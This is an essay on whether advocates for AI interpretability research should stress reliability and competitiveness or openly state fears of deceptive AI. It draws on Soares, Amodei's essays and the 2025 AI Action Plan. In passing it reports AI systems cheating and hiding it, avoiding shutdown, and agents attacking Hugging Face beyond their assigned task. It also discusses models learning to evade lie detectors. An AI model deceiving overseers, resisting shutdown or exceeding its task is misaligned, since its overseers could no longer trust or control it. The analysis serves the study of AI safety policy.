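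The main weakness in Leahy and Alfour's account is its assumption that the silent people agree with them. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, gave rough estimates in the comments on their essay. He put the chance of catastrophe at 35%. He thought it would fall to 25% with an American pause on building larger models, imposed by executive order, to 5% with a good regulator enforcing something like responsible scaling policies, and to 3% with a full international halt of ten years or more. Someone with these views would sensibly spend his time arguing for the regulator, and he would not be hiding a belief that only a halt could work.

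Paul Christiano, Leahy and Alfour's most prominent target, had evidently been open about the danger, which also complicates their case. They called his silence the "loudest", but according to Eric Neyman, who works for Christiano, a campaign group had been sending a truck around London's Parliament Square with a video in which Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20%. The group's director also worked at Conjecture. Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views, and that he often said it would be safer to build AI later and more slowly, though he usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult.

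Another commenter wanted people to state the risk without endorsing the most drastic remedy for it. He thought climate scientists had helped their cause by saying publicly that climate change was real, and that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt it. An interpretability advocate could easily follow this advice, since she is asking for research money rather than a halt to AI development.

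Leahy and Alfour also say that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leads people to believe something false. One reader objected that he predictably misleads people in this way by not mentioning that he takes iron supplements once a week. Greenblatt pointed out that nobody calls it lying when campaigners for partial cuts in nuclear weapons fail to add that world peace would be better, though he conceded that people's views on AI are less widely known. A listener can guess that a disarmament campaigner wants peace, but a senator who hears a pitch about dependable software has no way to guess that the speaker fears human extinction. The senator would also probably consider that fear more relevant than whether the speaker takes iron supplements.

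By 2026 many more people were speaking out. MIRI refers to calls from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a potential slowdown of the industry. This is close to what Leahy and Alfour had hoped for in 2023, that staff and leaders at AI companies would say publicly what they believed. Yet it doesn't entirely support their position, because Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributes the success of one such call partly to the decision not to spell out the full extent of the threat. Employees could sign because they wanted governments to be ready to act, even if they doubted that the time to act had come or disagreed about the danger.

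Most of this concerns AI policy in general. A minister can fund research into how models work without knowing how many experts fear extinction, and one grant proposal that leaves out the risk barely changes how often it is discussed. Many such omissions could still add up. An official who relied on the Federation of American Scientists memo and IFP's interpretability proposal in 2025 might have concluded that few researchers took scheming seriously.

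### When the research finds something alarming

Suppose an agency funds interpretability to make AI more reliable. Researchers later find signs inside a new model that it deceives its overseers in rare situations. The model is the most dependable on the market by every ordinary measure. An official who wanted reliability would see an excellent product with an unusual fault, and one who wanted to beat China would see a reason to deploy it before China has something as good. Only an official who already worried about deceptive AI would have a strong reason to hold the model back.

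This argument matters more for interpretability than for most research, because a detector prevents harm only if someone acts on its warning. In the earlier invented example, the reliability pitch put $12m into work on catastrophic risk and the risk pitch put in $9m. If the value of that money is proportional to the share of warnings officials act on, the risk pitch does more good when officials persuaded by reliability act on warnings less than three quarters as often as those persuaded by the risk. The calculation is less relevant to research that helps developers repair a model directly, because nobody has to give up a deployment.

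The competitiveness argument may even give officials a reason to ignore a warning. Soares reports that J. D. Vance, asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Soares found the answer encouraging, since Vance was at least thinking about the real problem. But advocates who spend years telling officials that interpretability will help them stay ahead of China strengthen the concern that made Vance hesitate.

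MIRI makes the same point about legislation. It expects ordinary political bargaining to reduce most protective laws to ineffective compromises, and thinks policymakers will pass and enforce strong ones only if they understand that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. *Some thoughts on mech interp* warns that interpretability will fix embarrassing mistakes and so bring more investment to the companies that are racing each other. It says this would be welcome if companies planned to stop at roughly the level of Anthropic's Claude 4 models, but none of them plans to.

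A good reply is that people can fund a research field without agreeing on why it matters. A hospital administrator, a general and a safety advocate can support the same budget for different reasons, and the research will produce the same findings. Those findings may then change people's minds. Soares himself says that reports of AI systems cheating and hiding it, or avoiding shutdown, have persuaded officials at least as much as advances in AI capabilities have. Interpretability research could produce more evidence of this kind, which could alarm even an official who funded the research in the hope of better software.

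The person who approves a grant is also often not the one who decides, years later, whether to deploy a model, since a company usually makes that decision. Explaining the danger to a grant officer therefore does little to ensure that anyone will heed a warning, although explaining it to a defence minister who will buy the finished system may matter a great deal.

The reply is convincing about the decision to fund research but weaker about what happens afterwards. People who support the same budget for different reasons may disagree as soon as a finding requires one of them to give something up.

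### The evidence that plain speech persuades

Soares thinks advocates underestimate how well people will respond to them. He argues that listeners pick up social cues, so an advocate who seems ashamed of her belief teaches them to find it shameful. He also thinks many advocates mistake their own discomfort at saying something unusual for evidence that listeners would react badly.

Soares's main evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before publication, they asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one cited a lack of time. Soares and Yudkowsky also got good responses from people with whom they had some distant connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church. Soares acknowledges that few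 of the famous people they emailed without an introduction replied, and that most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none had endorsed it publicly.

This is weak evidence for a general claim about persuasion. The seven were not a random sample of national security professionals, and nobody offered a similar group a milder book for comparison. Even in a random sample of seven, the same result would be consistent with a true rate of strong praise anywhere from about 30% to 96%. The people who control the budget were the least willing to be quoted, which is discouraging for anyone seeking money from Congress. The official at the dinner was worried before anyone spoke plainly, so that story shows that the guests had misjudged their listener, not that plain speech would have persuaded a sceptic. *MIRI's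 2025 Fundraiser* says that MIRI's work with policymakers "is paying dividends", but a fundraising appeal is unlikely to mention failures. Controlled experiments on persuasion would be more informative.

Soares's example from legislation is SB 1047, a California bill that he says would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares had advised the drafters to mention extinction explicitly and to make the bill stronger. One drafter, a friend of his, concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that Soares's advice was wrong. Soares instead pointed to politicians such as Vance and Senator Ted Cruz, who had attacked AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry. He thought they hadn't realized that anyone believed lives were at stake, and that people who feared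 extinction looked "fishy" when they asked only for annual reports. He admits that the episode is consistent with both his interpretation and his friend's.

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, challenged Soares on this in the comments. He argued that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and he couldn't see who would have switched to supporting it, certainly not the AI companies and investors who lobbied against the bill. Soares answered that he had no firm view on whether his version would have been more likely to pass. As far as he could remember, he had told the drafters at the time that it would be less likely to pass but would do more good for the public conversation.

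The two also disagree about why Washington became more receptive. Shlegeris gives almost all the credit to the growing abilities of AI systems, which made the warnings more believable. Soares replies that staff were already receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023, and that blunt advocates have done much of the persuading since. Neither has evidence to separate the two causes. Even Soares's friend, who was surprised by the endorsements, noted that even if plain speech worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

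Shlegeris agrees that people should state their concerns plainly when someone asks. He adds that they should acknowledge which of their claims the listener will find strange, because people dislike having a contentious belief presented as obvious. Another reader warned against asking officials to worry about a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, since most people have learned to ignore such appeals. Soares agrees, and says that the people making these appeals often don't think the chance is tiny.

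None of this evidence is about research funding. MIRI moved its priorities away from technical research in 2024. Its goal is to make a worldwide halt thinkable, and it is prepared to be "discounted or uninvited in the short term" to achieve that. Its June 2026 newsletter, *Announcing: AI StopWatch*, shows it still making its case through interviews and public events. A group that expects to persuade people over several years can accept losing some meetings. An interpretability laboratory that had until 15 March 2025 to influence the AI Action Plan could not so easily make up for being ignored.

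But the laboratory need not be as blunt as MIRI. In a footnote, Soares says that his idea of courage is compatible with politely telling a senator what one believes, offering to explain why later, and working together in the meantime where their interests overlap.

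## The case for stating both reasons openly

An advocate can tell a senator both what she believes and what he stands to gain. She might say that she wants interpretability research mainly to catch deceptive AI, and that the same research should make AI dependable enough for banks and armies to use. The senator can then support the research for either reason.

The best-known example of this approach is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published in April 2025. He had a commercial interest as well as a safety concern, because Anthropic sells AI models.

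### The order of Amodei's argument

Amodei starts with misalignment, writing that training might give a model the ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power. He says that questioning a model to find out whether it is deceptive is like asking someone whether he is a terrorist. He then turns to misuse.

He mentions lost business only after this. Companies keep AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical jobs because they can't put firm limits on its errors. In a few cases, such as mortgage decisions, he says the law is also an obstacle. He ends the list with scientific discovery and the question of whether AI systems might be sentient.

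Much later in the essay, he urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. He adds that Anthropic will try to use it to gain a "unique advantage", especially in industries that need to explain their decisions, and that competitors who don't want this to happen should invest more themselves.

The Federation of American Scientists memo uses commercial benefits to give officials a reason to pay, whereas Amodei wants the fear of losing customers to push other companies into research that he thinks would protect everyone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the general strategy as using "market-like forces" to spread responsible practices. For example, he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down.

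Amodei is also frank about the weakness of the risk argument. He wrote in 2025 that nobody had solid real-world evidence of models seeking power, and that some people found the theoretical arguments "laughably unconvincing". He sympathised both with them and with those who found the arguments compelling. The lack of evidence gives him a reason for the research that doesn't depend on agreement about the danger. If researchers could catch a model thinking deceitfully, they could settle the argument, which officials should want whether or not they already believe in the danger. However, while finding a deceptive plan would show that the danger was real, finding nothing would prove little if researchers could examine only part of the model with their tools.

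Amodei eventually wants a "brain scan" for AI, a checkup that would find tendencies to lie, weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, and a model's ordinary strengths and faults. Such a scan would serve both safety and reliability. In a footnote, however, he warns developers to be very hesitant about training production models on the output of interpretability tools. If developers train a model until a lie detector stops flagging it, the model may have stopped lying, or it may have learned to lie in ways the detector misses. A company that only wanted fewer invented facts might accept that risk, and an advocate who had talked only about reliability would struggle to explain why it shouldn't.

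### Three proposals and a change of mind

Amodei makes three proposals:

- **More research.** He asks companies, universities and non-profits to work on interpretability directly. Anthropic's own goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, although he would bet only on a dependable scan for very advanced models within five to ten years.
- **Disclosure.** Governments would require AI companies to publish their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and the public could see which ones were behaving more responsibly.
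- **Export controls.** The United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, which he thinks could give democracies a lead of one or two years. They could "spend" part of that lead on getting interpretability to work before they built the most powerful systems.

He opposed requiring companies to use interpretability, at least at that stage, because the methods were so new that it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". This objection is reasonable, since a company could have satisfied a vague requirement to "test with interpretability" by training one simple probe.

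None of the three proposals is a request for a government to fund research, so although the essay shows how an advocate can present both reasons, it offers no evidence that doing so wins grants.

A month earlier, Bau and colleagues had argued that understanding AI would help America get ahead. Amodei's export proposal also reverses that argument, because it would use an American lead to gain time for interpretability research. His plan depends on the government being willing to slow down once America is ahead. In another footnote, he says he is "quite skeptical" that even companies within democratic countries would slow down, given how much money is at stake. He thinks truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown "just barely possible", and that interpretability is the most likely source of such evidence.

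In 2026 Amodei began asking for much more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says that Anthropic and many other safety advocates had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws and export controls because these "felt like all that was possible". He had also worried that detailed rules written too early would miss the real dangers. He now wants outside experts to test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the others. Governments could block a model that failed. He doesn't say that the tests must use interpretability, so he has not clearly dropped his earlier objection to a mandate.

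He went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on the industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he said interpretability was one of the things that would benefit from the extra time. In November he wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it".

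The events he cites for changing his mind mostly concern what AI systems did. They include the hacking ability of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, which went beyond their assigned task. His guess that the decisive evidence would come from inside a model looks wrong so far.

### What Anthropic gains

In early 2025 Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Its president, Michael Froman, told him that a cynic would call Anthropic's talk of a mission "all marketing", and asked for counterexamples. Amodei's first was interpretability. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he first said that this research had "no commercial value", then corrected himself to "at least no commercial value" for the first four years. He added that such value was just starting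 to appear "in the distance".

Without the correction, the remark would contradict his warning to competitors. He never claimed that interpretability would stay unprofitable, and the "unique advantage" in his essay was still mostly a hope. He also told the council that understanding AI is a public good and that Anthropic had published all its work on the subject. This supports the case for public funding but makes a unique advantage harder to keep.

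Four years of unprofitable research is fairly good evidence that Anthropic cared about more than sales. Later research will be weaker evidence, because once interpretability earns money, any company might invest in it for that reason alone.

Anthropic also has far more at stake than it did then. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the company's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and that a planned share offering might value it at up to $2 trillion. The 2025 proposals suited Anthropic, because export controls hold back Chinese competitors and a disclosure law would have made other companies publish the kind of safety policy it already had. His appeal to rivals to do more interpretability research is harder to explain by self-interest, because Anthropic would lose some of its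 advantage if they did.

### Agreement without shared reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. Two judges might both rule that a landlord must repair a roof, one because she cares about fairness and the other because he thinks landlords can prevent leaks most cheaply. Sunstein says that when people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. In his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he suggests that such agreements are also common in democratic discussion outside the courts.

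In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein later distinguished these agreements from ones where people agree on an abstract phrase, such as "freedom of speech", but may disagree about what it requires. "Reliable AI" is such a phrase. Everyone favours it, and the dispute begins when a programme manager has to choose between a better lie detector and a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes. Safety advocates would get more from an agreement on something particular, such as a grant for detectors that still work on models trained to evade them.

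In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy, where some researchers worry about AI's present harms and others about its long-term dangers. They thought people might have exaggerated this division, and proposed that the two groups work together on selected policies while keeping their own perspectives. Supporters of interpretability research could do the same.

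Stix and Maas also warn that such agreements can be brittle, temporary and too vague. An agreement on interpretability could easily break down if someone found a cheaper way to make models reliable. Rakuten's conventional classifier, for instance, did about as well as Goodfire's probe. If companies could make their products reliable without looking inside them, an official who cared only about reliability would have no reason to keep paying for interpretability, but one who also understood the problem of deception would.

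Sunstein's theory doesn't require candour. He says that people who reach these agreements explain no more than they need to, and an advocate who leads with reliability could quote him in her defence. But the two judges can see that they differ in principle, whereas a senator who has never heard that models might deceive their overseers doesn't know that his reasons differ from the advocate's. If he does know, they can plan for cases where those reasons conflict. For instance, they might agree that researchers must test their tools on deliberately deceptive models, or that an agency must learn of any alarming result before a company deploys the model.

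### If officials keep only the commercial half

A government could accept the part about better products and beating China and ignore the rest. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown in September 2026 on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". A president who thinks this way might gladly adopt export controls but use the lead only to extend it.

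How much this matters depends on what an advocate loses by mentioning the risk at all. In the earlier invented example, the reliability pitch won $40m, of which $12m went to work relevant to catastrophic risk. Suppose an advocate who states both reasons also wins $40m. She then loses nothing by being open, because that work still gets $12m if officials ignore what she said about deception, and it gets more if they listen.

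Now suppose that talk of deceptive AI puts some officials off, so that she wins only $30m. If those who remain take the danger seriously, half of the money might go to relevant work, which is $15m. If they ignore it, the share stays at 30% and she gets $9m. With a probability *p* that they take it seriously, she can expect, in millions of dollars,

15*p* + 9(1 − *p*) = 9 + 6*p*

This is more than 12 only when *p* is above one half. If being open cut the total to $20m, she would get at most $10m and would have done better to talk about reliability. So the objection is strong when officials dislike hearing about the risk and are also unlikely to act on it, and weak when they are indifferent.

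Washington's response in 2026 was more mixed than Trump's remark suggests. Amodei had asked companies to admit "embedded evaluators", outside inspectors with almost the same access as employees, and he says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later advocated similar steps. So an administration that refused to slow down was willing to endorse some of his safety measures. But the endorsement came after the attack on Hugging Face, which may have persuaded officials more than anything Amodei wrote. It also concerned oversight of companies, which an official might support without giving interpretability researchers more money.

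### Whether a mixed message persuades anyone

Another objection is that each reason puts off people the other would persuade. Officials who want growth may dislike talk of disaster, and people who fear disaster may take talk of growth as a sign that the speaker isn't serious.

Reactions to Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus give this some support. The prospectus described to investors both enormous commercial promise and a risk to humanity. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* found paradoxes throughout, and noted that warnings took up nearly a third of the document, including one about harm from "opaque or unsteerable behaviour". The Los Angeles Times columnist was struck by how far Anthropic went in telling investors that humanity's future was at stake. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the prospectus played the danger down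 "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

Readers have treated Amodei's essays similarly. Romero says that readings of the September essay ranged from a marketing ploy before the share offering to a proposal that fell far short. Earlier in the year, Amodei had advised people to avoid "doomerism", meaning quasi-religious discussion of AI risk. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei presented himself as the sensible middle by belittling people who were more worried than he was. An advocate can avoid this objection by stating both reasons without criticising people who state only one.

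The argument may still have persuaded some people, despite complaints from both sides. Romero also reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for Amodei's September proposal. Much of the suspicion comes from Amodei's position. A university researcher who gave the same two reasons would have no share offering to explain, though she would have a much smaller audience.

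An advocate who is open about both reasons can still emphasize one. She can spend nine minutes of a ten-minute meeting on China if the senator would rather talk about that, provided she also tells him that she worries about deception and how much. To check whether she is being open, she can ask herself if she would mind each audience reading what she gave the other. AE Studio's two versions of its clean-energy essay do badly on this check because only one included the warning about superintelligence. Amodei's 2025 essay does better because he gave competitors, officials and worried researchers the same text.

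## Does the reliability argument win support?

Advocates who lead with reliability and competitiveness are betting that officials will fund interpretability more generously if they hear about dependable American AI rather than catastrophe. The AI Action Plan looks like stronger evidence that they are right than AE Studio's meetings with Republicans. The White House endorsed interpretability research in the plan in July 2025, four months after several groups had asked for such research on grounds of reliability and national strength.

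### From a request for comments to a national plan

The White House's request for comments, which the National Science Foundation published in February 2025, drew more than 10,000 responses. Respondents had to state that the government could reuse the contents "without attribution", so outsiders can't trace a sentence in the plan to a particular submission with any certainty.

Many respondents wrote in similar terms. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, called today's AI "fundamentally insecure and unreliable" in its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025). In its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed ways to build trust in American AI and deny advantages to adversaries. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) and two other Stanford groups argued that federal research funding, including for work on interpretability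 and robustness, would help America keep its edge over China.

Some respondents gave danger more prominence. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), another advocacy group, warned that AI with advanced biological and cyber abilities could severely harm national security. ARI wanted the government's AI Safety Institute to test leading models regularly and keep the White House informed. This was a risk argument, but it concerned misuse rather than deceptive AI.

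The White House published the plan on 23 July. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* web page lists "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" as one of fifteen headings in the first of the plan's three parts. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archived copy of the text, gives the reasoning. Technologists know broadly how language models work but often can't explain why a model produced a specific output. This makes a system's behaviour hard to predict, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence, national security or other settings "where lives are at stake". The White House expected breakthroughs to let the country use AI more fully in high-stakes national security work.

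It recommended three actions:

- **A research programme.** The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military technology, would lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness. Its partners would be the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main office for testing AI models.
- **A place in the national research plan.** The government would give priority to fundamental advances in the same three subjects when it next updated its strategy for AI research.
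- **A hackathon.** Several agencies and their academic partners would invite talented people from American universities to test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control over their use, and security weaknesses.

The first recommendation led to AI Forge, which the three agencies announced in June 2026.

### What the White House took and what it left

The section resembles some of the proposals closely.

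| Request | Who made it | What the White House did |
|---|---|---|
| Run interpretability research through defence agencies | IFP | Put DARPA in charge |
| Make interpretability a priority in the national research plan | Federation of American Scientists memo | Agreed |
| Have agencies and outside experts attack high-stakes systems to find weaknesses | Federation of American Scientists memo | Proposed a hackathon |
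| Offer prizes and promise in advance to buy solutions | IFP | Left this out of the section |
| Favour interpretable systems in government purchasing | Federation of American Scientists memo | Left this out of the section |
| Create a working group on interpretability and control standards | Bau and colleagues | Left this out of the section |
| Reserve computing power for interpretability research | Bau and colleagues | Proposed wider access to computing and private models for researchers in general |

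The White House adopted the requests that set a direction. Most of those it left out would have committed the government to buying something or changed how it bought things. The White House also named no sum for the research, and its plan contains nothing on the scale of the "grand challenge" IFP wanted.

The reason the White House gave in July is nearly the same as the one IFP gave in March. IFP wrote that basic reliability problems were slowing the armed forces' use of AI, and that current systems lacked transparency and behaved unexpectedly in unfamiliar settings. Nothing in the section matches the main claim of Bau and colleagues, that whoever understands AI will dominate the industry. The official web page opens with a race for "global dominance", but the White House did not present interpretability as the way to win it.

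The White House also passed up an obvious chance to make the commercial argument. Elsewhere in the plan, it calls slow adoption the main obstacle to getting the full benefit of AI, and says sectors such as health care are especially slow, partly because people distrust the technology or don't understand it. In that section, it proposes places to try out AI tools under relaxed rules, national standards for particular industries, and studies of productivity, but not interpretability.

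So if any version of the reliability argument succeeded, it was the military one. The plan isn't evidence that an advocate can persuade a minister by saying interpretability will help hospitals trust AI. It also isn't evidence that officials fully accept the risk argument, because the section doesn't mention models that deceive their overseers.

### Why the sequence proves little

Officials had heard the argument well before 2025. The Federation of American Scientists memo repeats a warning about adoption from the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI). NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* (2021) recommends more federal funding for research on security and robustness, including work to advance interpretability so that users can better understand whether a system is working as intended. The memo also borrows the term "justified confidence," which engineers use for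 the grounds people need before they depend on a system.

The Federation of American Scientists memo also notes that the government's research plans of 2019 and 2023 had described many of the same problems. In 2024 the House Science Committee passed a bill called the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have authorised a federal centre to evaluate AI. The White House had listed the explainability of AI outputs as a topic before anyone responded to its request. This makes it harder to credit the submissions with the result.

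Suppose an observer begins with even odds on whether the submissions made a real difference. She thinks the section had a 90% chance of appearing if they did, and a 70% chance if they didn't, because the idea was already in circulation. (Both figures are invented.) After she sees the section, her probability that the submissions mattered should be

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.56

She has learned very little. If she had thought the section was only 10% likely without the submissions, the same calculation would give 0.9, but the history makes an estimate as low as 10% hard to defend.

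Dean Ball, the plan's main drafter, was then an adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave after leaving, he said that agencies sent in conflicting comments on a draft and that whoever "held the pen", which was Ball for most of the process, had to choose between them. A handful of people may therefore have decided what went into the section, and they may have had reasons they didn't publish.

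Ball came close to describing such a practice in Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a podcast recorded about eleven months after the plan came out. He had expected AI models with frightening hacking abilities by late 2025 or early 2026, but Washington had not. He therefore wrote both for readers as they were and for the same readers in the near future, when they would be "30% more AGI pilled" (more convinced that extremely capable AI is coming). He hoped they would then reread the document and see it differently. He conceded that critics might find this too clever, but he thought the task required it.

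Ball was talking about the whole plan and didn't single out interpretability. But if he wrote that section in the same spirit, the reliability argument may not have persuaded him of anything. It may only have given him a reason that the rest of the government would approve. That would still help advocates, but it would mean that the argument worked because someone in the right job already took powerful AI seriously, and hearing about the risk may have convinced him to do so.

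### The risk argument also got into the plan

Comparing proposals within the plan is more informative than looking at the timing. Some proposals that rested on danger succeeded, which suggests that officials in 2025 were willing to act on such arguments. The White House warned that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It gave CAISI the job of checking leading models for these risks. This was much of what ARI had asked for.

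The government dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured the AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and renamed it CAISI. The Biden administration had set up the institute in 2023. Lutnick kept its work on the dangers of AI in cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, so the new name did not end its research on catastrophic risks.

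This suggests that advocates could have avoided the word "safety" and still discussed the subject, which is a narrower lesson than "talk about reliability". Officials seem to have disliked the label, which they associated with the previous administration and perhaps with regulation. They were much less hostile to discussion of specific dangers that involved an enemy or a weapon. It is harder to tell whether advocates could also have discussed AI that deceives its own developers, because few people made that argument to the White House and the interpretability submissions gave it little space.

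### A warm welcome and a shortage of money

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, observed that early reaction was largely positive. It thought this might be because the White House had adopted so many of the ideas that prominent respondents sent in, such as continued federal research into interpretability.

People concerned with the safety of advanced AI were among those who approved. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, Bullock (2025) listed the interpretability section second and judged that each of the three actions would probably help make the most advanced AI more secure. ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* describes a "major investment" in interpretability as central to the plan and calls the opacity of models a serious national security risk.

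"Major investment" was a generous description, since the White House had announced no money. In *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Federation of American Scientists called the section a promising step and noted that it had made similar proposals itself. But it warned that the plan would "remain aspirational" without money, staff and deadlines. It found the administration's ambitions hard to reconcile with its deep cuts to budgets and staff across the government.

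The complaint was especially relevant to interpretability, because the National Science Foundation was one of the three agencies supposed to run the new programme. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), the computer scientist Raj Korpan wrote that the administration had cancelled more than 1,600 of the foundation's active grants, some of them for basic AI research. He also accused the administration of illegally withholding billions of dollars that Congress had approved. Chinasa Okolo, another contributor, pointed out that the foundation pays for much of the country's computing research. She thought the administration's proposal to cut the foundation's budget drastically would undermine the plan's goals.

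The plan's interpretability recommendations also drew criticism from the right. Five days after the plan came out, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published an article titled *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The article calls the recommendations "modest given the potential risks" and says the proposed partnership is not urgent or large enough for the problem. It cites research in which language models deceived people and schemed, and stresses that this work didn't come from "AI doomers". It asks for a dedicated national effort on interpretability.

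That is the risk argument, made to conservative readers and centred on deception. One article can't show how conservatives in general would have responded, but it does show that someone writing for them thought the argument would be respectable as long as she kept her distance from the people most associated with it. AEI also found that about a third of the plan's recommended actions had no lead agency, and that nobody had said whether there would be new funding.

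The argument for leading with reliability is that it increases funding, so the money mattered more than the wording. Ball told Statecraft that his office controlled no budget. Its endorsement could make it respectable for an agency to ask for interpretability research, but Congress or the agency still had to find the money. An agency can also fund such research by moving money from other research. If the National Science Foundation had paid for a $10m interpretability programme by cancelling $10m of grants on the robustness of AI, the field might have gained almost nothing.

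By January 2026, the House Science Committee could list large sums connected with the plan. The National Science Foundation had offered up to $100m for laboratories that scientists could run remotely and $75m for open AI models for science, to which the chipmaker Nvidia added $77m. On interpretability, the committee repeated the White House's recommendation and reported no award. Six months after the plan, the argument had won a mention at the top of government but little visible money.

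In the same paragraph, however, the committee's staff explained AI "control" to members of Congress as making sure that AI systems remain under human control. The White House had used the term without defining it, in a section about military usefulness. The staff's definition is much closer to what safety advocates worry about. Nobody had to open with the risk of catastrophe to get it into a congressional briefing, which gives some support to Ball's hope that people would come to read the plan differently.

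### Experiments on framing

In experiments, researchers can separate the effect of a message from other events in Washington by giving similar groups of people different messages and comparing the results. But most of these experiments involve the general public, and they usually measure opinions rather than budget decisions.

The most relevant study on AI is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which tested the common worry that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI already does. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out the best-looking results afterwards.

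The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. In every group, people worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones.

Both sides can use this finding. An advocate who leads with reliability can say she is addressing the concern people feel more strongly. One who gives both reasons can reply that mentioning catastrophe did not reduce that concern, so a senator who hears about deceptive AI will probably not forget about unreliable AI. The second point matters more for a ten-minute meeting, because advocates usually leave out catastrophic risk for fear that it will distract from everything else. But Hoes and Gilardi measured what people worried about, so their result doesn't rule out that a senator might worry about both kinds of harm and still think less of the person who raised the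 stranger one.

Climate researchers have studied for longer whether advocates should talk about side benefits. In *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world*, Bain and colleagues (2016) surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries. People who believed that action on climate change would bring economic and scientific progress, or a more caring community, were more willing to act. This link was about as strong as the link between willingness to act and believing that climate change is important, and it was similar among people who doubted that climate change was real. Advocates of the reliability argument would like a similar finding for AI, because this one suggests that people can support a policy for its side benefits without accepting the danger.

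Bernauer and McGrath (2016) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*. In two experiments with 1,675 people in total, some read the usual justification for cutting emissions, that it reduces the risks of climate change. Others read that it would bring new technology and jobs, stronger communities or better health. The alternative justifications did not reliably increase support, and Bernauer and McGrath advised keeping the reduction of climate risk as the main argument.

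Much of the disagreement comes from the methods. Bain and colleagues asked people what they already believed. Someone who likes climate policy for other reasons may also be inclined to believe that it will create jobs, in which case that belief isn't the reason for her support. Bernauer and McGrath changed what people read, which better tests what an advocate can achieve by choosing different words. Both results could be correct if believing in side benefits increases support but a short message isn't enough to create that belief.

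For interpretability, this would mean that a demonstration persuades officials more than a memo promising more reliable AI. Watching an interpretability tool find a fault that ordinary testing missed gives them a reason to believe in the benefit, which a memo may not provide.

The experiments also do not rule out small effects. If 400 people read each of two messages and about half of each group supports the policy, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 7 percentage points, so researchers could easily miss a true gain of 4 points. A gain of that size would make little difference in one conversation with a senator, but it might matter across a hundred close decisions.

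Feinberg and Willer found larger effects with a different technique, *moral reframing*, in which advocates connect a policy to moral values the audience already holds. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), they found that environmental campaigners usually talked about harm and care, which liberals tend to emphasise more than conservatives do. When Feinberg and Willer instead described pollution as a violation of purity, the gap between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes largely disappeared.

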